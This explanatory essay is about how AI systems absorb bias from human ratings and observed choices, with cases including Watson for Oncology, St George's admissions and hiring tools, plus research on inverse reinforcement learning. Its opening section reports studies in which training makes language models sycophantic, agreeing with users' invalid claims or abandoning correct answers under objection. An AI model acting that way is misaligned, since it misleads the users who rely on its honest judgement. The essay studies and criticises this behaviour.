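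Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, came with much larger changes on one measure, whether a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Those scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. The same stage lowered scores on a second measure, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The example answers were therefore at least as important as the ratings. Yang and colleagues argue that responsibility may lie less with human preferences than with the developers who select the training data.

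Their result doesn't show that the signal OpenAI added was harmless. The three open models learned from prepared sets of comparisons, whereas the April update used reactions from ChatGPT's users. The result is also compatible with Shapira's analysis, in which ratings increase sycophancy only where the reward favours agreement. Even if the average effect is small, a product can still fail seriously when its developer gives one signal too much weight.

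In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. They calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the request, 8.6 points where users of a public website voted, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

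The collections differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, website voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters from five countries leaned against it by 2.3 points. Nationality alone can't explain the gap, because the questions and the instructions to raters also differed. A reward model trained on the website votes would learn to favour agreement with such claims, while one trained on the other collection would learn a slight preference against it.

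Developers also use AI models as judges, which saves the cost of human raters, but someone must still decide what counts as a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge grade answers by values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness and empathy. A small model trained on grades that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on grades that played them down. Adding a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, averaging 6.97 points across 14 models. Retraining on better ratings would therefore only partly address inappropriate agreement in an assistant with memory.

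### Watson for Oncology and its few teachers

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments to doctors, learned from very few experts. IBM began training it in 2012 with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. The health news site STAT investigated the product in 2017, and Scientific American republished the article as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson searched the medical literature for studies to display beside its advice, but the advice came entirely from training by the hospital's doctors.

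STAT's reporters watched a training session for Watson in which three oncologists and five IBM engineers worked through bladder cancer cases. For each type of patient, the doctors had to mark treatments green for recommended, orange for an alternative or red for not recommended. One question was what to do when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any option, and one of the doctors said it was hard to mark a treatment green without evidence, but they still had to choose a colour. The labels were the doctors' preferences, and the training took no account of whether patients treated that way had lived longer.

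Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience with many patients is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely see an unusual cancer should have access to that experience. This is a reasonable argument for having experts train the system, provided that users know whose experience they are getting, but many didn't know. A doctor at a Florida hospital, for example, told patients that Watson was like a "worldwide consultation".

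STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two 2017 presentations by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. According to the slides, only one or two doctors supplied the recommendations used to train Watson for each type of cancer. The training cases were "synthetic", meaning that the doctors had invented the patients. There were between 106 cases, for ovarian cancer, and 635, for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

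The slides listed "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. The slides did not mention harm to any patient.

IBM disputed the report, telling Fortune that it was "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). IBM pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines, and said that its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding case came from system testing and did not involve a real patient. It added that Watson was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement.

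The hospital also defended the use of invented cases. It said developers had started with real patients' records in 2014, but standards of care change so quickly that past records "do not necessarily reflect the newest standards". It added that invented cases could cover a wider range of treatments than patients had received. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* reports the same defence.

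The first point is sound. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, told STAT that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week. But invented cases stay current only if doctors keep writing new ones. Kris admitted that updating Watson had been "a struggle", and Norden's slides also described it as slow to adapt. The defence also explains only why the patients were invented, not why one or two doctors decided how to treat them.

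### Why agreement with doctors is weak evidence

Most of the published research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of local doctors. The results varied widely. At a hospital in Copenhagen, concordance was about 33%, and the hospital dropped the project. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported 91% across 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* found 66.9% among 175 patients.

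Some of this variation depends on what counts as a match. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, explain that Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies and used a generous standard, counting a match if the doctors' choice fell into either of the first two categories. A review of cancer software, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, lists a Chinese study of breast cancer chemotherapy with 69.4% agreement, but Watson had put the doctors' choice in its top category in only 25.1% of cases.

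Agreement also tended to be lower where doctors have less evidence. In the study of 175 patients, it was 87.5% for the earliest stage of cancer and 47.1% for the most advanced, although the Shanghai results do not follow this pattern. Local conditions also mattered. In South Korea, the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

These percentages don't measure whether patients did better. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, doctors choose it for 80 patients in 100, and Watson agrees with the doctors on 90. If the doctors are right in all ten disagreements, Watson chooses the best treatment for 70 patients. If Watson is right in all ten, it chooses the best treatment for 90. So the same agreement rate could mean that following Watson would harm some patients or help some, and only evidence about outcomes can distinguish the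 two. Low agreement is just as ambiguous, since Watson might be wrong or the local doctors might be out of date.

High agreement can also mean that a system has little to add. Watson recommended chemotherapy that doctors at the Florida hospital had already identified. It had more to add at a hospital in Mongolia that employed no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its advice nearly 100% of the time. Patients there may well have benefited, because the alternative was a generalist with little training in cancer. But that figure measures how far the doctors deferred to Watson, and they were the least able to notice a mistake. Norden conceded in the slides that IBM's concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

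### Choosing the teachers

Experts disagree too, and a reward model does not record why. Suppose the developer of the back-pain assistant asks doctors at two hospitals to compare an answer that recommends surgery referral with one that recommends physiotherapy. At the first hospital 90% prefer referral, and at the second 30% do. With equal numbers of raters from each, 60% prefer referral, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward score about 0.4 higher. If three-quarters of the raters come from the second hospital, the share falls to 45% and training favours physiotherapy instead, even though no doctor has changed their mind.

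The formula can also give the same score when two hospitals have different standards and when a single group of doctors all find the case difficult, because both situations can produce a 60% preference. In the first situation, users should ask which hospital's patients are more like their own, and in the second, they should treat the advice as uncertain. A developer can preserve this distinction by recording who gave each rating and reporting results for each group, but it is lost once the ratings are combined into a single score.

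More ratings from the same people would not help, and methods that infer people's aims from their behaviour also depend on whose behaviour they observe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative pools of raters and checking whether the preference for agreement is concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. A representative pool may be the wrong aim for medical advice, since most people can't judge a chemotherapy regimen. Watson's designers had good reason to want specialists, but they were wrong to rely on one or two for each cancer, from one hospital with generally affluent patients, and then sell the system around the world.

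IBM could have shown users where the advice came from, whatever legal duty those specialists owed to patients they would never meet. Norden's slides proposed that IBM either train Watson on more cases, with statisticians helping to set the minimum number, or base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and label Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches separately. Those labels would have let a doctor in Copenhagen distinguish published guidelines from the preferences of doctors in New York. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal.

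## How does a system learn from choices it only observes?

The oncologists who trained Watson knew they were teaching it. When a system learns from observed choices instead, the simplest method is to treat every past decision as the right answer and use it as the label. Engineers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning.

A system can imitate people's choices without knowing why they made them or what the results were. This makes imitation attractive when outcomes become known late or never. A medical school, for instance, doesn't find out how the applicants it rejected would have done as its students.

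### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

A model that copies an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert, as psychologists found half a century ago. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, observed that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same clinician to judge identical cases differently. This random variation can only reduce accuracy, so a formula that captured the clinician's usual strategy without the variation might do better than the clinician.

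Goldberg tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the form

judgement ≈ *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁,

where the *x*s are a patient's scores and the *w*s are the weights that best reproduce that psychologist's ratings. The patients' real diagnoses played no part in the fitting. Goldberg then checked both the psychologists and their models against those diagnoses, using a correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and the models 0.31, and 86% of the models beat the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still won 72% of the comparisons.

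The gain is small. It arose because psychologists, on average, lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained by picking up patterns in the scores that simple addition misses. In Goldberg's data, the formula predicted a typical psychologist's ratings with a correlation of 0.77. If everything outside the formula had been random error, the psychologist's accuracy would have been about 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24. The actual figure was 0.28, because some departures from the formula reflected those patterns.

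In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviewed this and similar studies, including his own 1971 study of graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. That study compared the admissions committee's ratings of students with the ratings that teaching staff gave them later. For each study, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also built 10,000 formulas with randomly sized weights. They kept the direction of each factor, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every factor equal weight.

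| What people predicted | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The models beat the people in every row, but random weights did about as well as the models or better. The benefit therefore came mostly from applying any sensible formula consistently, and very little came from the experts' sense of how much each factor should count. According to Dawes, people know what to look for but are bad at combining the information. The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, but the pattern holds across the table. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies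 slightly better than their models, and Goldberg reversed that result by rescaling the financial ratios.

Goldberg recommended modelling experts only when there are no outcomes to learn from. In his own data, a formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, while the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35. Modelling that average did no better, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

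### Why consistent bias survives

Suppose an admissions officer gives every applicant from one district 5 points too few, and the officer's scores also vary randomly by about 10 points from day to day. Nobody could detect the 5-point penalty in a single file because of this variation. Over 400 files from the district, the random variation in the average score shrinks to roughly 10/√400 = 0.5 points, while the 5-point penalty remains. A model fitted to those files will deduct about 5 points from every applicant in the district.

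Data from more officers helps only if their biases differ. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a model fitted to several judges will smooth out their individual quirks, but if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the model will also give that information the wrong weight.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's in London, began writing a program to carry out the first screening of applicants. This stage mattered because, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its 2,500 annual applicants on their written applications alone, and about 70% of those it interviewed received an offer. Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors, the benefit that Goldberg had measured.

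Franglen did by hand what a training program now does automatically. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to match, and kept changing them until, by 1979, the results agreed closely with the selection panel's. IEEE Spectrum reports agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, while *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes the same figure as a correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 his program was doing all of the initial selection.

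The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost 3 points on average.

Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, has described first-hand how this came out. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns about discrimination, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. In November 1986 Collier happened to pass Evans's open door while Evans was entering applications, and asked him to change only the sex and race recorded for one applicant. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties. Franglen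 then walked in, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and a fellow senior lecturer, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school, which cooperated with the inquiry and offered places to three people it had turned down. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven and revised its procedures.

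The Commission also criticised the staff. Many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report the bias. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selection should find out what such a program contains, and that nobody should have sole responsibility for any stage.

Accounts differ on how much the school's leaders knew. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school said it had no idea the program took account of race and that nobody had raised the point when the program was reviewed. According to IEEE Spectrum, however, an internal review noticed that the rules used names and places of birth. Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, but this did not excuse them, because the past admissions were themselves discriminatory.

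The make-up of the student body gave little sign of the program's bias. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so a count of enrolled students alone would have suggested that St George's was doing better than its neighbours. Younge explains that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out, compared with 11% of Caucasian students. Many minority students had therefore got in on their grades, without being screened by the program.

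The program discriminated, but it also made an existing practice visible and measurable. A human selector who is given the same form twice, with a different name the second time, may remember the first. Collier ran the equivalent test on the program in moments. IEEE Spectrum notes that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught because its program provided concrete evidence. But the evidence was useful only once somebody willing to act had seen it, and by then the program had screened every applicant for four years.

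The *British Medical Journal* editorial used the 90 to 95% figure to argue that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. The selectors were certainly biased, but the figure can't rule out that the program was worse. If it counts matching decisions, the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10% of applicants, or 100 to 200 people in 2,000. That is more than the 60 who may have lost an interview through discrimination. The program could have treated minority applicants noticeably more harshly or more leniently than the panel did, with much the same overall agreement. To check for this, the school would have had to compare the program with the panel separately for each group.

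### How imitation can widen a gap

The model that agrees more closely with past decisions can even be the more discriminatory of two. Suppose 500 people in group A and 500 in group B apply for interviews, and all are equally qualified. Selectors pick 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Group membership is the only information in the files that helps to predict whom they pick.

A model trained on these decisions will give everyone in group A a 0.6 chance of selection and everyone in group B a 0.4 chance. If the school interviews everybody whose predicted chance is above one half, it will interview all of group A and none of group B. The back-pain tool's cut-off had the same effect. The developer then compares possible models by how often they agree with the selectors:

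| Model | Picks from A | Picks from B | Agreement with selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group, picks if chance is above one half | 500 | 0 | 60% |
| Picks at random at the selectors' own rates | about 300 | about 200 | about 52% |
| Ignores group, picks everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The model in the top row, which excludes group B, matches the selectors' decisions on 600 of the 1,000 people, made up of the 300 they picked from group A and the 300 they rejected from group B. The model that treats everyone alike matches their decisions only on the 500 people they picked. Even a model that reproduces the selectors' actual rates matches fewer decisions than the top-row model. A developer who looks only at agreement with the selectors will therefore choose the most discriminatory model in the table.

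The selectors favoured group A, but not every time, which is why the 200 people from group B got interviews. The model kept the preference and removed the variation. Goldberg's argument for modelling experts holds only if the consistent part of their judgement is the part worth keeping.

Real applicants differ in their qualifications, so a biased model rarely excludes an entire group. The penalty matters most for people near the cut-off. Showing the scores without a cut-off would keep the gap at 0.6 to 0.4, but if the school filled its 500 interviews from the top of a ranked list, group A would again get them all. Deleting the group field may not help much either, because other details can stand in for it. St George's program inferred race from surnames and birthplaces, and Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool marked down graduates of all-women's colleges.

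### Tools that learn from recruiters and committees

More than two decades after St George's, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin took a similar approach to doctoral admissions. A member of staff and a graduate student built a system called GRADE to save the admissions committee time. Inside Higher Ed reports that they trained it on past admissions decisions to predict how likely the committee was to approve an applicant, and that it gave the prediction as a score out of five and listed the factors that most affected the score. According to the radio programme Texas Standard, the department used GRADE from 2013 until early 2020.

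GRADE's explanations would have let a reader see which factors raised or lowered a score, something few people at St George's could do. But its score predicted the committee's approval, and a high score did not mean the applicant would do good research. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student who publicly criticised the system, asked what the department would have looked like without it and answered, "We'll never know." Such a tool is hard to evaluate because a department has no record of how the people it turned away would have done there.

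Hiring software can learn from several kinds of choice. A recruitment website can record which profiles a recruiter opens or saves, whom they contact and whom the employer eventually hires. Any of these can serve as the label, and each produces a different model. Upturn's *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias* examines the tools used at each step of hiring and notes that products that seem to do the same job may rely on completely different data. Its conclusion that "most hiring algorithms will drift toward bias by default" is a judgement about how the tools work, not a measured rate.

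Developers have a practical reason to prefer clicks to hires, which is that clicks provide far more examples. A recruiter who hires one person may have opened fifty profiles. But the recruiter clicks before reading the full profile, based on what the list shows, perhaps a name, a photograph and a current employer. A model trained on clicks therefore learns which applicants make a good first impression on recruiters. If the website then uses that model to rank the list, recruiters may never read the work history of applicants who make a poor first impression.

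### Whether quick choices carry more bias

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models trained on quick, automatic choices are more biased than models trained on considered ones. The researchers asked 981 Americans to choose four films to watch from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name, assigned at random, suggested their race and sex. A preference for films recommended by people of one's own group therefore could not reflect the films' quality.

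The experiment varied time pressure. Some participants had five minutes, a warning that this was not long, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For the unhurried participants, the increase was 1.4 points, which was only weakly distinguishable from zero.

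Agan and colleagues then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same other participants. The model trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, compared with about 1 position for the model trained on unhurried choices.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, participants showed no statistically significant preference for their own group, with or without time pressure. The small preference measured was, if anything, larger without time pressure (0.8 points against 0.5), which does not support the idea that rushing makes people's choices more biased. Yet the models trained on those choices ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 positions when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones.

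A model can show a clear bias even when the choices it learned from do not, because individual choices vary for many reasons the model has no information about. Its predictions average over that variation, much as averaging 400 files revealed the admissions officer's 5 points. Ranking adds to the effect because even a trivial difference, such as predicted chances of 18.0% and 18.5% for two films, puts one above the other. A developer who tests the training data for bias and finds nothing significant therefore has to test the model's rankings as well.

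To see whether the pattern appears outside the laboratory, Agan and colleagues audited two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks posts, and users react to posts quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users said they gave more thought to choosing friends. In the United States, 662 people shared their screens, went through the first 60 posts in their feed, and rated how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher than other posts that the user wanted to see just as much. Posts by same-race friends in the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked nearly as high as other posts in the next quarter up. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same contrast in India, where they compared Hindu and Muslim users.

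The audit is weaker evidence about the cause than the film experiments, because the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them, and the researchers could not see how either system works. Together, the results make it plausible that quick choices are worse training data, but the second film experiment leaves some doubt about the explanation.

The same concern applies to experts. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that a system trained to automate a radiologist predicts the diagnosis the radiologist makes in the moment, while its designers hope for the one the radiologist would reach on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues want algorithms to infer what people have in mind, which is harder than only predicting what they do.

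A simpler first step is for the developer to record the conditions under which people made each choice. The back-pain clinic could note how long each appointment lasted and how late in the session it came, then check whether the gap between fluent English speakers and patients who needed an interpreter was wider in hurried appointments. If so, training only on unhurried appointments would reduce the gap that the model learns, though it would leave fewer examples. If the gap was just as wide when doctors had plenty of time, selecting unhurried appointments would not reduce it.

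## Can a system correct for bias in the choices it learns from?

Selecting unhurried appointments only changes which past decisions a model copies. To correct a bias, a developer needs to know what better decisions would have been. The developer can try to infer what the decision-makers wanted to achieve and separate it from their mistakes, but records of choices rarely include people's reasons. The developer can also train the model on what happened afterwards, but a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

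### Inferring aims from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate what a person wants by searching for a reward that would explain their behaviour. Cursor worked in the other direction when it chose a reward and trained Tab to maximise it.

When circumstances change, a model that infers what people are trying to achieve is more useful than one that copies their past choices. If a new treatment for back pain comes out, a model that imitates past referrals has no examples of it, but a model of how doctors weigh pain relief against the risks of surgery could still assess it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a similar use in self-driving cars, where developers infer rewards from expert drivers and apply them in places the car has not driven before.

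People don't always choose the option they value most, so most methods assume "noisy rationality", in which a person is more likely to choose a better option but may choose a worse one. If *V*(*a*) is the value a person places on option *a*, the probability of choosing it is proportional to the exponential of that value:

P(*a*) ∝ e^(β*V*(*a*)).

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the "rationality constant". At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for ratings with β added.

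Suppose a doctor at the back-pain clinic refers 5 in every 100 patients with the same findings. According to the formula, β times the difference in value between referral and conservative care is ln(5/95), or about −2.9. If β is 1, she values conservative care 2.9 points above referral, and if β is 2, about 1.5 points. Her choices can't show which β is right, but she prefers conservative care either way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong guess about how randomly a person acts only rescales the inferred reward. The method needs some randomness, because a doctor who never refers anybody reveals which option she prefers but not how strongly.

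### Two explanations for the same record

Noisy rationality treats every mistake as random, but many are not. The doctor who refers 5 in 100 may judge that surgery would harm most of these patients. Or she may believe that it would help many of them, but overlook the option in a short appointment unless the patient mentions it. The records would be identical, so the formula above would imply in both cases that she dislikes referral. But a tool that served her aims should recommend conservative care in the first case and remind her about referral in the second.

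Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation cannot solve this problem. They describe a person as a combination of a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is then π = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. So even an observer who could predict everything the doctor would do could not deduce what she wants.

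Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The doctor wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake.
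- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails every time.

Any explanation must contain enough information to produce the doctor's behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing more. Reversing both the aims and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. A doctor who tries to help her patients and usually succeeds behaves just like one who tries to harm them and usually fails.

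Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. A developer has to supply such assumptions to the system. The developer might assume, for example, that a doctor who notices an option and still declines it has judged it to be worse. Assuming only that doctors want their patients to recover isn't enough, because the doctor wants that under both explanations.

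With that assumption, the clinic could run an experiment that displays referral as an option in a random half of the doctor's appointments. If she refers 25 in 100 patients when she sees the option and 5 in 100 when she doesn't, she was probably overlooking it. If she refers 5 in 100 either way, she was probably rejecting it. But automation bias could also raise the rate, if she takes the display as a recommendation.

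*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people as having limited attention. Standard methods assume unlimited attention but may still find a reward that fits a person's behaviour. In a simulated driving task, the researchers let the standard method explain behaviour with an added bonus for driving over ice. With that bonus, a driver who fails to notice ice can look like one who enjoys driving over it.

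The doctor may also have good reasons that the record leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A suits the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B suits the rest. Doctors choose correctly every time, but the dataset omits blood pressure. With the standard method, B might then appear better and a quarter of the decisions might look like mistakes. A tool that "corrected" them would give those patients the wrong treatment.

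Benac and colleagues developed a way to calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded decisions look close to optimal. They tested it on simulated tasks and on data from intensive care. The method can't recover the missing facts, and it assumes the doctors are experts. But a large amount would give a developer reason not to treat every departure from the usual pattern as an error.

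### How much damage a wrong assumption does

The standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of using a wrong model with simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares had positive or negative value. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also made random errors. The researchers inferred each person's reward, used it to plan a route, and calculated what share of the maximum true reward the route would earn.

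| How the method treated people's errors | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed there were none | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned them from tasks where the person's aims were known | 89.5% |
| Learned errors and aims together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned errors and aims together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without an initial assumption that people are good at getting what they want, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. Yet this version was better at predicting what people would do, getting 72% of the perfect planner's moves right on new grids, compared with 64% for the version in the row above. A developer who judged these methods by how well they predict people's choices would have picked the one that inferred their aims worst.

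Learning the errors had its own drawback, because the neural network only approximated people's planning. For people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation yielded 98% of the best reward, while the method in the third row yielded 87%.

Chan and colleagues found that wrongly treating a biased person as noisily rational can be worse than keeping one's initial guess. But they also found that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one, if the model of the bias is right. In their driving example, a rational driver takes the same path whether or not the driver cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. Identifying the type of bias was often enough, even without its exact strength. These results also come from simulations, in which the researchers knew the bias because they had chosen it.

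Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, investigated how accurate the model of a person has to be. They proved that a tiny difference between assumed and real behaviour can ruin the inference, but only by constructing an unusual bias that affects exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a milder condition, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

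where *D* measures the average difference between the assumed and real behaviour, and *c* is a constant that depends on how people's choices respond to the reward. Halving *D* therefore halves the maximum expected error. The condition roughly means that if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the researchers' model of the players came closer to their real behaviour. This is encouraging for efforts to model human error better, but a developer can't calculate *D* without already knowing what people want. The proof also assumes that a correct model of a person's errors would identify a single reward.

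Another hopeful result is that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, which Laidlaw (2021) proved in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. Suppose a doctor refers patients whenever the chance that surgery will help exceeds 20%. At exactly 20%, she is indifferent between a 1 in 5 chance of missing a useful operation and a 4 in 5 chance of making a needless referral, so she must consider the missed operation four times as bad. Her decisions about patients near 20% reveal a lot about this trade-off, while her decisions about patients at 1% or 99% reveal almost nothing. Preferences can be identified this way even for people who do not decide optimally. The analysis covers single decisions between two options.

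Some of the people a system observes are still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, found that if an observer knows only that a person's mistakes become rarer on average, the observer can learn which option is best but can't reliably learn how much better it is. If the person's choices also settle into noisy rationality, where they pick better options more often but not always, the observer can recover the values from how often the person picks each option. A clinic that trains its tool on junior doctors' choices would therefore need the stronger assumption to hold to learn how they weigh one benefit against another.

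People can also misjudge the results of their own decisions. Suppose a treatment works for 40% of patients, but a doctor counts half of its failures as successes. She believes it works for 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of patients. If she misjudges other treatments in the same way, she will make the same choices as an unbiased doctor whose treatments are as successful as she believes hers are. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that no method that observes only choices can tell these two doctors apart better than guessing would.

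Biechy and colleagues also showed that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict one's beliefs, by making a person's favoured option fail repeatedly and seeing whether they give it up. A hospital can't make treatments fail, though it might try this with invented cases. Checking the patients' outcomes would be simpler, because one doctor's treatment works for 40% of them and the other's for 70%.

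### When past decisions hide the outcomes

A developer who trains on outcomes doesn't have to guess anybody's motives. But past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan. The bank accepts 60, and 6 of them default, a default rate of 10%. The bank can't observe whether the 40 it rejected would have repaid. The default rate for all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 6%, if all 40 would have repaid, to 46%, if all 40 would have defaulted. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow this range, because a bank that accepts 60,000 of 100,000 applicants and sees 6,000 defaults has the same range.

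A model trained on the accepted applicants can also be badly wrong about the others. Suppose the loan officer usually rejects people without savings but accepts ten who bring a letter promising them a job, and one of the ten defaults. The bank records savings but not letters. A model trained on its data will estimate that people without savings default only 10% of the time, and may recommend accepting all of them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model's estimates apply only to the kind of person a human has already selected.

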